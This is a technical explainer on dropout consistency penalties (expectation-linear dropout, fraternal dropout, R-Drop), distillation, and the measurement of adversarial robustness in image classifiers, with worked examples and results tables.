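# Dropout consistency regularisation and adversarial robustness: R-Drop, expectation-linear dropout and feature distillation

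## Dropout, adversarial examples and the two kinds of accuracy

Dropout is a method for training neural networks that is meant to reduce overfitting, which happens when a large network fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. At each training step, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units. The remaining units form a smaller network, called a sub-model, so training samples from a very large set of sub-models that share one set of weights. At test time all the units stay on, so the predictions come from the full model, which was almost never run during training.

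From 2016 on, several research groups added a consistency regulariser to the training loss, a term that penalises disagreement between two outputs for the same example. Expectation-linear dropout (ELD) compares the output of a sub-model with that of the full model, while fraternal dropout and R-Drop compare the outputs of two sub-models. Feature distillation, a related technique, compares a network's internal activations with those of a teacher network.

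In *R-Drop*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue on theoretical grounds that these penalties bring the sub-models and the full model closer together. Their experiments do not test whether the penalties also help a network resist inputs altered by an attacker while staying accurate on ordinary ones. The 18 datasets cover translation, summarisation, language understanding, language modelling and image classification, all in their ordinary form, so much of the evidence on resistance to attack has to come from related work.

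### Dropout on a small network

Take one layer of a network and write its output as a vector $h$. Dropout draws a random vector $\xi$ of the same length, the mask, and computes

$$h_\xi = \frac{1}{p}\,\xi \odot h, \qquad \xi_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } p\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Each entry of the mask is an independent Bernoulli variable, in effect a weighted coin, and $p$ is the keep probability. (Much software asks for the drop rate, $1-p$, which is an easy way to get a setting wrong.) The factor $1/p$ keeps the scale right. A unit that survives in half the passes has to count double when it does survive, or the layers above would receive weaker signals in training than at test time.

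Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and its last hidden layer has two units with outputs 1 and 0.5. The score for "cat" is the sum of the two, and the score for "dog" is always 0. To turn scores $z_k$ (practitioners call them logits) into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. With a keep probability of one half there are four equally likely masks:

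| Units kept | Score for cat | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0.95 |
| First only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of the four sub-models | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Full model (no mask, no scaling) | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The sub-models' average score equals the full model's score because addition is linear, but their average probability differs from the full model's by 0.05 because softmax is nonlinear. This is a small example of the inference gap, the difference between the sub-models' average output and the full model's output.

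Averaging over the dropout masks by hand is possible with two units, but a layer of 100 units has $2^{100}$ masks, roughly $10^{30}$. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016) point out in *Dropout with Expectation-Linear Regularization* that the prediction should be the average over the whole ensemble, but this average cannot be computed in practice, so the standard approach is to run the full model once and treat the result as an approximation.

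### Measuring error and disagreement

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. If the photograph shows a cat, the full model above has a loss of $-\ln 0.82 = 0.20$, and the sub-model with both units off has a loss of 0.69. Ordinary dropout training minimises the average of this loss over random masks. It doesn't compare the outputs under different masks, so two sub-models may both favour "cat" but give it quite different probabilities.

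For that comparison R-Drop uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let $P$ be the sub-model that keeps only the first unit, with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, and let $Q$ be the one that keeps only the second, with 0.73 and 0.27. Then

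$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.88\ln\frac{0.88}{0.73} + 0.12\ln\frac{0.12}{0.27} \approx 0.067$$

Swapping the two gives about 0.083. This asymmetry is a problem when there is no reason to treat either sub-model as the reference, so R-Drop averages the two directions, which gives 0.075 here.

The cross-entropy of $Q$ against a full target distribution $P$ equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ plus the entropy of $P$, which depends only on $P$. When $P$ is fixed, minimising the cross-entropy is therefore equivalent to minimising the KL divergence.

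### Distillation

Distillation relies on fixed targets of this kind. It trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced it as a way to compress a large network, or an ensemble of networks, into a small one. They reasoned that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot.

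Because those probabilities are so small, Hinton and colleagues divide every score by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A higher temperature flattens the distribution: the full model's 0.82 for "cat" becomes 0.57 at $T=5$. A typical loss then mixes the true labels with the teacher's outputs. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, write it as

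$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\text{student}, \text{label}) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 setting the balance.

The original distillation experiments show how much a student network can learn from a teacher network's outputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network with dropout, and it made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. When they removed every 3 from the student's training data, it got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. After they raised the bias for that class (a constant added to its score), it got only 14 wrong. The student had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs on the other digits.

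The teacher can come from the same network as the student. One can read ELD as distilling the full model into its own sub-models, and R-Drop as using two sub-models as each other's teachers.

### Adversarial examples and the search for them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. Suppose the classifier correctly puts an image $x$ in class $c$. An altered image $z$ is adversarial if it is a valid image within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and the classifier puts it in any class other than $c$. The definition needs a distance limit because an attacker could otherwise substitute a different picture.

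Most work on image classifiers uses the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values between 0 and 255. The attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

To find a damaging combination, the attacker runs training backwards, in a sense. Training changes the weights to lower the loss; the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

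1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step, often 2/255, in its own direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters, not its size.
4. Project back: where a value has strayed past the limit, return it to the edge.
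5. Repeat from step 2, typically for 10 or 20 rounds.

A pixel with an original value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. PGD might start it at 103, move it to 105, 107 and 109, and then bring it back to 108. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which preceded PGD and needs less computation, takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture held up less well than they hoped, at least for networks unlike their own. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives the correct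 class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and can be rounded to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients, using up to 5,000 queries per image. One published defence looked almost fully robust under the cross-entropy attack alone, with accuracy falling from 81.30% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images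 to 79.67%. Under all four attacks, its accuracy fell to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Distillation had earlier seemed to work as a defence, until Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that got past it, as Takahashi and colleagues recount. A consistency penalty may well change the size of a network's scores, so a good result against PGD alone is weak evidence that the network has become harder to fool.

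Leaving dropout on at test time adds a complication, because the output then changes from one run to the next. For randomised networks, Croce and Hein average the gradient over 20 passes before each PGD step. R-Drop and ELD predict with the full model, which is deterministic, so the standard version of AutoAttack applies to them.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted is to put the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

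$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes, for instance all those within 8/255. The attacker solves the inner maximum to find the worst change to the image, and the trainer solves the outer minimum to find weights for which even the worst change does little harm. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps, which added seven gradient computations to every update. FGSM takes less computation, but at the 8/255 limit, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that one kind of change and had no resistance to PGD.

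PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a low loss does not guarantee robustness, which has to be measured after training. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network with ordinary training scored 95.2% on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Their published network later scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, three points below the 47.04% that Croce and Hein list as its previously reported robust accuracy. Several other defences in their comparison lost thirty points or more. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still rank adversarial training among the most effective defences, though it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

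### Two accuracies and one score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack of a given strength, and the figure is meaningful only if both are specified. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack of that strength, because a better attack can only lower it.

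To rank networks on both at once, many researchers use the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $A$:

$$H = \frac{2\,C\,A}{C + A}$$

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, call the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy the Harmonic Robustness Score, and Wang and colleagues call it the Natural-Robustness Ratio. One method in their comparison has a clean accuracy of 85.50% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 37.20% under AutoAttack. The ordinary average of the two is 61.35, but the harmonic mean is $2 \times 85.50 \times 37.20 / 122.70 = 51.84$, because it gives more weight to the smaller number. A network with 95% clean accuracy and no robustness would have an average of 47.5 and a harmonic mean of zero.

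When two methods have similar scores, the choice of mean can change which one ranks higher. In the same comparison, a method with 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy has a higher ordinary average than one with 82.27% and 50.75%, but a lower harmonic mean (62.56 against 62.78). Both means weight clean and robust accuracy equally. Clean accuracy deserves more weight for a system that is seldom attacked, and Devaguptapu and colleagues give a weighted version for such cases.

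The choice of attack matters far more. Devaguptapu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, after ordinary training with no defence. Its clean accuracy was 93.48% and its robust accuracy under PGD was 24.27%, giving a harmonic mean of 38.53. Under single-step FGSM with the same perturbation limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 52.43%, which gives a harmonic mean of 67.18. That is higher than the 63.61 reached under AutoAttack by the best adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

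## The gap between the sub-models and the full model, and the ELD penalty

Ma and colleagues designed the ELD penalty to shrink the inference gap. Write $h(x,s)$ for a network's output on input $x$ under mask $s$, and $S$ for the mask as a random variable. Averaging the sub-models gives $\mathbb{E}_S[h(x,S)]$. The full model takes a shortcut and runs the average mask through the network once, which gives $h(x,\mathbb{E}[S])$. With the $1/p$ scaling, every entry of the average mask is 1, so this is just the network with all its units on. The inference gap is the distance between the two results:

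$$\text{gap}(x) = \big\|\, \mathbb{E}_S[h(x,S)] - h(x,\mathbb{E}[S]) \,\big\|_2$$

The double bars mean ordinary Euclidean distance. Ma and colleagues average the gap over inputs to describe a whole network. For classifiers, they take $h$ to be the softmax probabilities. This choice changes the measured gap, which for the cat-and-dog network is 0.07 in the probabilities and zero in the scores.

### One unit and four masks

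Hidden units can produce a gap too. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common kind, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0. For example, a ReLU might have inputs 1 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and a keep probability of one half. The mask then multiplies each input by 0 or 2 with equal probability.

| Mask | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
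| (2, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | −4 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the masks | 1 | 2 |
| Full model, mask (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Inference gap | 0 | 1 |
| Mask variance | 13 | 6 |

Mask variance is the average squared distance between the output under one mask and the average output over all masks. It measures how much the sub-models' outputs differ from one another, whereas the gap measures how far their average is from the full model's output. In this example, removing the ReLU eliminates the gap but more than doubles the variance.

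The gap comes from the mask (0, 2). It makes the weighted sum −4, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the average omits the negative value that would have offset the 6. If the second weight were 2 instead of −2, no mask could make the sum negative. The outputs would be 10, 6, 4 and 0, and their average, 5, would equal the full model's output. The mask variance would still be 13. A single ReLU unit therefore has a gap only on inputs where its sum is positive under some masks and negative under others.

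This limits what one can learn from tests on networks without ReLUs. *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) finds that the average output of 1,000 sampled sub-models closely matches that of the scaled full model, but in networks without ReLUs. The match in those networks follows from algebra, and any difference is sampling error.

### The difference in loss

Some authors also use "inconsistency" to mean the difference between the full model's loss and the average loss of the sub-models. Liang and colleagues bound this difference in their analysis of R-Drop. In the cat-and-dog network, the full model has a loss of 0.20 and the sub-models have an average loss of 0.30, even though the gap in scores is zero.

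A difference in loss between the sub-models and the full model can be useful, because dropout's regularisation can come from it. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) studied generalized linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and showed that dropout there acts, to a first approximation, like a penalty on the squared weights after the inputs are rescaled. The scores of these models have no inference gap. The penalty comes from the amount by which the average loss under dropout exceeds the full model's loss, so at least in these models, forcing that difference to zero would also remove the regularisation.

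### Whether the full model is only an approximation

To call the gap an error, one has to believe that the average over sub-models is the correct prediction. Ma and colleagues justify this by treating the mask as a latent variable, meaning a variable that affects the output but that nobody observes. The probability of a label $y$ is then an average over masks:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_s p(s)\, p(y\mid x,s)$$

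Fitting this model directly would mean minimising the negative logarithm of the average probability. Dropout training minimises the average of the negative logarithms instead. Theorem 1 of Ma and colleagues relates the two by Jensen's inequality:

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_S\big[p(y\mid x,S)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_S\big[-\log p(y\mid x,S)\big]$$

In the cat-and-dog network, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.30. Dropout training thus lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged model. On this reading, the full model approximates the average with little computation.

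Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) rejected that reading in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*. They proved that the same training objective bounds the losses of a family of models, so the inequality does not single out the arithmetic average. One member uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiates the result and rescales it to sum to one. In the cat-and-dog network, the geometric mean gives "cat" exactly 0.82, the same as the full model, so the gap disappears with this average.

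The slack in the bound also differs between members of the family. For the arithmetic average it is roughly

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(p)}{2\,(\mathbb{E}[p])^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class under a random mask. In the cat-and-dog network this comes to 0.026, close to the true slack of 0.029. Less variation between masks means less slack, and the full model has none. Melis and colleagues conclude that dropout trains the full model first and foremost, and the noisy models only to varying extents.

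To test this, Melis and colleagues took a language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and lowered the dropout rate only at evaluation. The cross-entropy on the training text fell steadily, from 2.878 at the original rate to 2.731 with no dropout. This supports their view, but only for fit to the training data. Lowering the dropout rate can also shift the average prediction. This bias is the same inference gap, and they offer no remedy for it.

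Direct comparisons of the full model with the average of its sub-models give different results on different tasks. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) uses networks small enough to run under all $2^{20}$ masks, about a million, and takes the geometric mean of the outputs for each test example. The error rate of this mean is very close to that of the full model. For deeper networks, *Maxout Networks* (2013) reports that the geometric mean of sampled sub-models approaches the full model's prediction, in KL divergence, as the number of samples grows. Ma and colleagues define the gap using the arithmetic mean, so neither result measures it. Models with similar error rates can also predict different probabilities.

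In language modelling, the full model may even predict better than the average over dropout masks. Żołna, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Fraternal Dropout*, compared the two on the Penn Treebank with a recurrent network, which reads text word by word and carries a hidden state forward. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, for which lower is better. The average over 50 masks had a test perplexity of 62.1, against 58.8 for the full model. Ten masks gave 63.7, so sampling error explains part of the shortfall, though the improvement from ten to 50 was small. On the image benchmarks of Ma and colleagues, the average over masks beats the full model after ordinary dropout training, so there is more reason to expect a benefit from closing the gap there than on the Penn Treebank.

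### How the gap builds up with depth

Ma and colleagues call a layer expectation-linear on a set of inputs if its gap is zero for every input in the set. A layer that only computes weighted sums and adds constants satisfies this everywhere. The requirement is too strict for curved functions such as the logistic function, so they call a layer $\delta$-approximately expectation-linear if its gap, averaged over the distribution of inputs, is below $\delta$. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so the gap is small for inputs that keep its argument near zero.

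Theorem 2 formalises this intuition. Suppose a typical input lies within a distance $C$ of some input with no gap, even under the worst mask, and the layer stretches small changes in its input by a factor of at most $B$ (the operator norm of its derivative). Then the average gap is at most $2BC$.

For a deep network, let each layer have a gap of at most $\delta$, a stretch factor of at most $B$, a mean mask value of at most $\gamma$ and an expected mask variance of at most $\sigma^2$. Here $\gamma$ is the keep probability, because Ma and colleagues multiply a surviving unit by 1 and not by $1/p$. Their proof adds one layer at a time. If $\Delta_L$ bounds the gap after $L$ layers, then

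$$\Delta_{L+1} = \delta + B\gamma\sigma + B\gamma\,\Delta_L$$

The new layer has its own gap, $\delta$. Its inputs vary from mask to mask, which adds up to $B\gamma\sigma$. It also stretches the gap that it inherits by a factor of up to $B\gamma$. Unrolling the recursion gives Theorem 3:

$$\Delta_L = (B\gamma)^{L-1}\delta + (\delta + B\gamma\sigma)\,\frac{1-(B\gamma)^{L-1}}{1-B\gamma}$$

How fast the bound grows with depth depends on $B\gamma$. For a ten-layer network with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is 0.12 when $B\gamma = 0.5$, and adding more layers barely changes it. When $B\gamma = 1$, the bound grows by 0.11 per layer and reaches 1.00. When $B\gamma = 2$, it roughly doubles with each layer and reaches 112.

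Two lists of class probabilities are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so every classifier satisfies a bound of 112. Theorem 3 is more useful for showing which quantities to keep small. Ma and colleagues use it to explain why dropout works well with a max-norm constraint, which caps the length of the weight vector feeding each unit and so tends to keep $B$ small. The bound also depends on mask variance through $\sigma$, so it is tighter when the sub-models agree more closely, provided that the layers' own gaps are small.

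Theorem 4 deals with a different worry: a network might have a small gap on its training examples and a large one elsewhere. With probability at least $1-\nu$, the average gap on $n$ training examples differs from the true average by less than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(2\alpha\,\big(1+\gamma^{L/2}\big)\,B^L + \beta\sqrt{\log(1/\nu)}\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ limits the length of the inputs and $\beta$ the size of the outputs. The difference shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but the factor $B^L$ can swamp that. For inputs of length 1, $B = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$, five layers and 50,000 examples, the first term alone contributes 0.34. The gap that Ma and colleagues estimated for ordinary dropout on CIFAR-10 was 0.0139, so a guarantee of this size would say very little about it.

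### The penalty and its one-mask approximation

The ELD objective adds the average squared gap to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ell(D;\theta) + \lambda V, \qquad V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_S[h(x_i,S)] - h(x_i,\mathbb{E}[S])\,\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the training data $D$ under weights $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the ordinary dropout loss takes the place of $-\ell$. The average over masks inside $V$ is the very thing that nobody can compute, so Ma and colleagues replace it with the output under a single mask:

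$$V \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\,h(x_i,s_i) - h(x_i,\mathbb{E}[S])\,\big\|_2^2$$

A training step runs each image once under a random dropout mask and once through the full model, with every unit on. It then adds $\lambda$ times the squared distance between the two outputs to the cross-entropy loss. The full-model pass is the extra computation compared with ordinary dropout.

The replacement changes what the penalty measures, because the average over masks now falls outside the square. Write $\mu$ for the average output over masks and $\bar h$ for the full model's output. Then

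$$\mathbb{E}_S\|h(x,S)-\bar h\|_2^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\|h(x,S)-\mu\|_2^2}_{\text{mask variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|\mu-\bar h\|_2^2}_{\text{squared gap}}$$

This split of the penalty follows from the definition of variance, though Ma and colleagues do not make it. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. For the ReLU unit with four masks, the squared distances from the full model's output of 1 are 1, 25, 1 and 1. Their average is 7, the sum of the variance (6) and the squared gap (1).

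Without the ReLU, the same unit has no gap but a sampled penalty of 13, so ELD as implemented would penalise it almost twice as heavily as the version with the ReLU, which does have a gap. When mask variance is much larger than the squared gap, the penalty acts mainly on the variance, so it can fall during training without the gap shrinking.

Two independent masks, $s$ and $s'$, give an unbiased estimate of the squared gap, because the expected value of $(h(x,s)-\bar h)\cdot(h(x,s')-\bar h)$ is $\|\mu-\bar h\|_2^2$. This estimate requires another pass and is noisier.

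Anyone implementing the penalty must also choose which of the two passes receives its gradients. Żołna et al. and Liang et al. both describe ELD as sending gradients through the sub-model only, so the full model's output serves as a fixed target, like the teacher's output in distillation. Ma et al. do not mention this restriction in their own description.

For the ReLU unit, holding the full model's output fixed when computing gradients can widen the gap instead of narrowing it. Near the weights (3, −2), the gap equals minus half the second weight. If gradients flow through both passes, the gradient of the sampled penalty, averaged over the masks, is (4, −1). A small training step then lowers the first weight and raises the second, so the gap narrows. If the full model's output is held fixed, the averaged gradient is (6, 1), so the step lowers both weights and the gap widens. The penalty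 still falls because the mask variance drops by more than the squared gap rises. This example trains one unit on the penalty alone, so it shows only that the gap can widen.

Żołna and colleagues tried a version of ELD that also trained the full model on the correct answers, and found that it made the network harder to optimise. Letting more gradient through the full model may therefore not be an improvement.

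### What a small gap can cost

A network can reach a gap of zero by being useless. If it gives every class the same probability on every input, all its sub-models agree with one another and with the full model. Ma and colleagues therefore ask how much log-likelihood a network must give up to keep $V$ below a chosen limit $\delta$. Theorem 5 bounds the loss per training example by

$$c_1\beta^2\Big(\|\hat\eta\|_2-\frac{\delta}{4\beta}\Big)^2 e^{-c_2\delta/4\beta}$$

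where $\hat\eta$ stands for the output-layer weights of the best unconstrained network, $\beta$ limits the length of the last hidden layer's output, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the data.

The proof starts from the best unconstrained network and multiplies its output weights by a number below 1, small enough to meet the limit. This shrinks all the scores and brings the class probabilities closer together. Multiplying the scores of the cat-and-dog network by 0.1 cuts the error in each class probability from 0.05 to 0.0001 but raises the full model's loss from 0.20 to 0.62.

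Networks that favour one class by a wide margin under every mask lose little, because the margin can shrink somewhat and still be large. Theorem 6 covers the opposite case, where predictions are already close to uniform and flattening them changes little. Ma and colleagues leave open whether some distributions in between are provably hard.

They describe these results as bounds on the loss in accuracy, but the theorems bound the loss in log-likelihood. When all its units are on, the network in the proof is less confident than before but classifies exactly as many images correctly, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the highest one highest.

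### Experiments on three image benchmarks

Ma and colleagues tested ELD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used only unaltered test images, so the results cover only clean accuracy.

For MNIST, they trained six fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Dropout removed half the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs. For the two CIFAR sets, they used three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by two fully connected layers of 2,048 units. The drop rates rose from 0.1 at the input to 0.5 in the upper layers. They trained each network five times and compared ELD with ordinary dropout. For both methods, they tested the full model and an average over 100 random masks. The figures below are percentage error rates.

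| Data and network | Dropout, full model | Dropout, 100 masks | ELD, full model | ELD, 100 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 logistic | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 ReLU | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 ReLU, max-norm | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| MNIST, 3 × 2,048 ReLU, max-norm | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, 2 × 4,096 ReLU, max-norm | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
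| MNIST, 2 × 8,192 ReLU, max-norm | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 12.82 | 12.16 | 12.20 | 12.21 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 37.22 | 36.01 | 36.25 | 36.10 |

ELD lowered the full model's error in all eight cases. The MNIST gains are small in absolute terms. The largest, from 1.23% to 1.07%, amounts to 16 of the 10,000 test images. But the standard deviations over the five runs were only two or three images, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

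On the CIFAR sets, averaging 100 masks after ordinary dropout training already gave about the same error as ELD. ELD brought the full model to that level with a single pass at test time but did not improve the average itself, as one would expect if ELD works by reducing the inference gap. The max-norm results also fit the theory, since adding the constraint to the ReLU network with three layers of 1,024 units cut the advantage of 100-mask averaging over the full model from 0.15 points to 0.03.

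On all five MNIST networks with ReLUs, the full model trained with ELD did better than either average over masks, though by only 0.01 points on the network without max-norm. Ma and colleagues suggest that 100 masks may be too few for a good average. Another possible explanation, based on Melis and colleagues' argument, is that the full model can itself be the better predictor.

For AllConv, which has only convolutional layers, ELD recovered less of the improvement from averaging. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 10.86%, against 11.18% for ordinary dropout and 10.58% for the average over 100 masks. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures were 35.10%, 35.50% and 34.43%. Dropout distillation, an earlier method for approximating the average over sub-models, did about as well as ELD, with errors of 10.81% on CIFAR-10 and 35.07% on CIFAR-100.

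ELD has also had some success outside image classification. Żołna and colleagues ran it 208 times on the Penn Treebank with randomly varied settings. The best run reached a validation perplexity of 59.4, against 60.7 for their baseline, but only six runs beat the baseline.

### Whether the gap itself shrank

Ma and colleagues estimated the gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for a range of penalty strengths. For MNIST they reported only error rates.

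| $\lambda$ | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-100 error (%) | CIFAR-100 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.82 | 0.0139 | 37.22 | 0.0881 |
| 0.1 | 12.52 | 0.0128 | 36.75 | 0.0711 |
| 0.5 | 12.38 | 0.0104 | 36.25 | 0.0590 |
| 1 | 12.20 | 0.0095 | 37.01 | 0.0529 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 0.0089 | 37.18 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 12.84 | 0.0085 | 37.58 | 0.0467 |
| 10 | 13.10 | 0.0077 | 38.01 | 0.0411 |

The estimated gap fell by about a third at the settings with the lowest error. Stronger penalties reduced it further but increased the error, and at $\lambda = 10$ both networks did worse than with ordinary dropout. A smaller gap therefore does not guarantee better accuracy. A strong penalty may flatten the predictions, as in the proof of Theorem 5, or suppress so much variation between masks that dropout regularises less.

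The headline gains also depend on a well-chosen $\lambda$. Ma and colleagues say they tuned their settings on validation data. In all eight cases, the error they report for ELD is also the lowest test error in their sweep over $\lambda$, so the gains are close to the largest the method could have produced.

Ma and colleagues estimated each gap from 100 random masks, so their estimates contain some sampling noise. If the mask variance is $v$ and the true gap is zero, the estimate will typically be near $\sqrt{v/100}$. In the cat-and-dog network, the two class probabilities have a combined mask variance of 0.06, which would produce an apparent gap of about 0.024, more than the 0.0139 estimated for CIFAR-10. ELD also lowers mask variance, so some of the measured fall in the gap may be a fall in noise. Ma and colleagues did not report the mask variance of their networks, so we can't tell from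 their figures how much.

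## Making two sub-models agree: fraternal dropout and R-Drop

When mask variance is much larger than the inference gap, ELD mostly makes the sub-models agree. Fraternal dropout does this directly by comparing two sub-models, without using the full model in training. Żołna and colleagues designed it for recurrent networks, where they expected differences between masks to accumulate from one word to the next. R-Drop, published in 2021, also compares two sub-models but measures their disagreement with KL divergence instead of squared distance.

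### The fraternal dropout penalty

Two copies of a network with the same weights read the same text under independent dropout masks, $s$ and $s'$. At each position $t$, a copy produces a vector of scores $z_t$, with one score for every word in the vocabulary, and has a cross-entropy loss $\ell_t$ for the word that comes next. The training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{2}\big(\ell_t(s_t)+\ell_t(s'_t)\big)\;+\;\frac{\kappa}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|z_t(s_t)-z_t(s'_t)\big\|_2^2$$

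where $T$ is the length of the text, $m$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty compares the scores before the softmax. It adds almost no computation of its own, because the two passes already supply the scores. The second pass does need memory, though, and Żołna and colleagues halved the batch size to make room for it.

On average, the penalty at one position is twice the mask variance of the scores. To see this, write $\mu$ for the average score vector over masks and expand the square. The two masks are independent, so the product term averages to $\|\mu\|_2^2$:

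$$\mathbb{E}\|z(s)-z(s')\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z(s)\|_2^2+\mathbb{E}\|z(s')\|_2^2-2\|\mu\|_2^2 = 2\big(\mathbb{E}\|z(s)\|_2^2-\|\mu\|_2^2\big)$$

The last bracket is the mask variance. In the cat-and-dog network, the score for "cat" is 3, 2, 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 1.25. The average squared difference over all 16 pairs of masks is 2.5.

Żołna and colleagues also proved that the fraternal penalty is at most four times the sampled ELD penalty. Their proof inserts the full model's output $\bar h$ between the two sub-models and bounds the squared distance between them by twice the sum of their squared distances from $\bar h$. This is looser than it needs to be. The sampled ELD penalty equals the mask variance plus the squared gap, so when both penalties use the same outputs,

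$$\text{fraternal penalty} = 2\,\big(\text{sampled ELD penalty}-\text{squared gap}\big)$$

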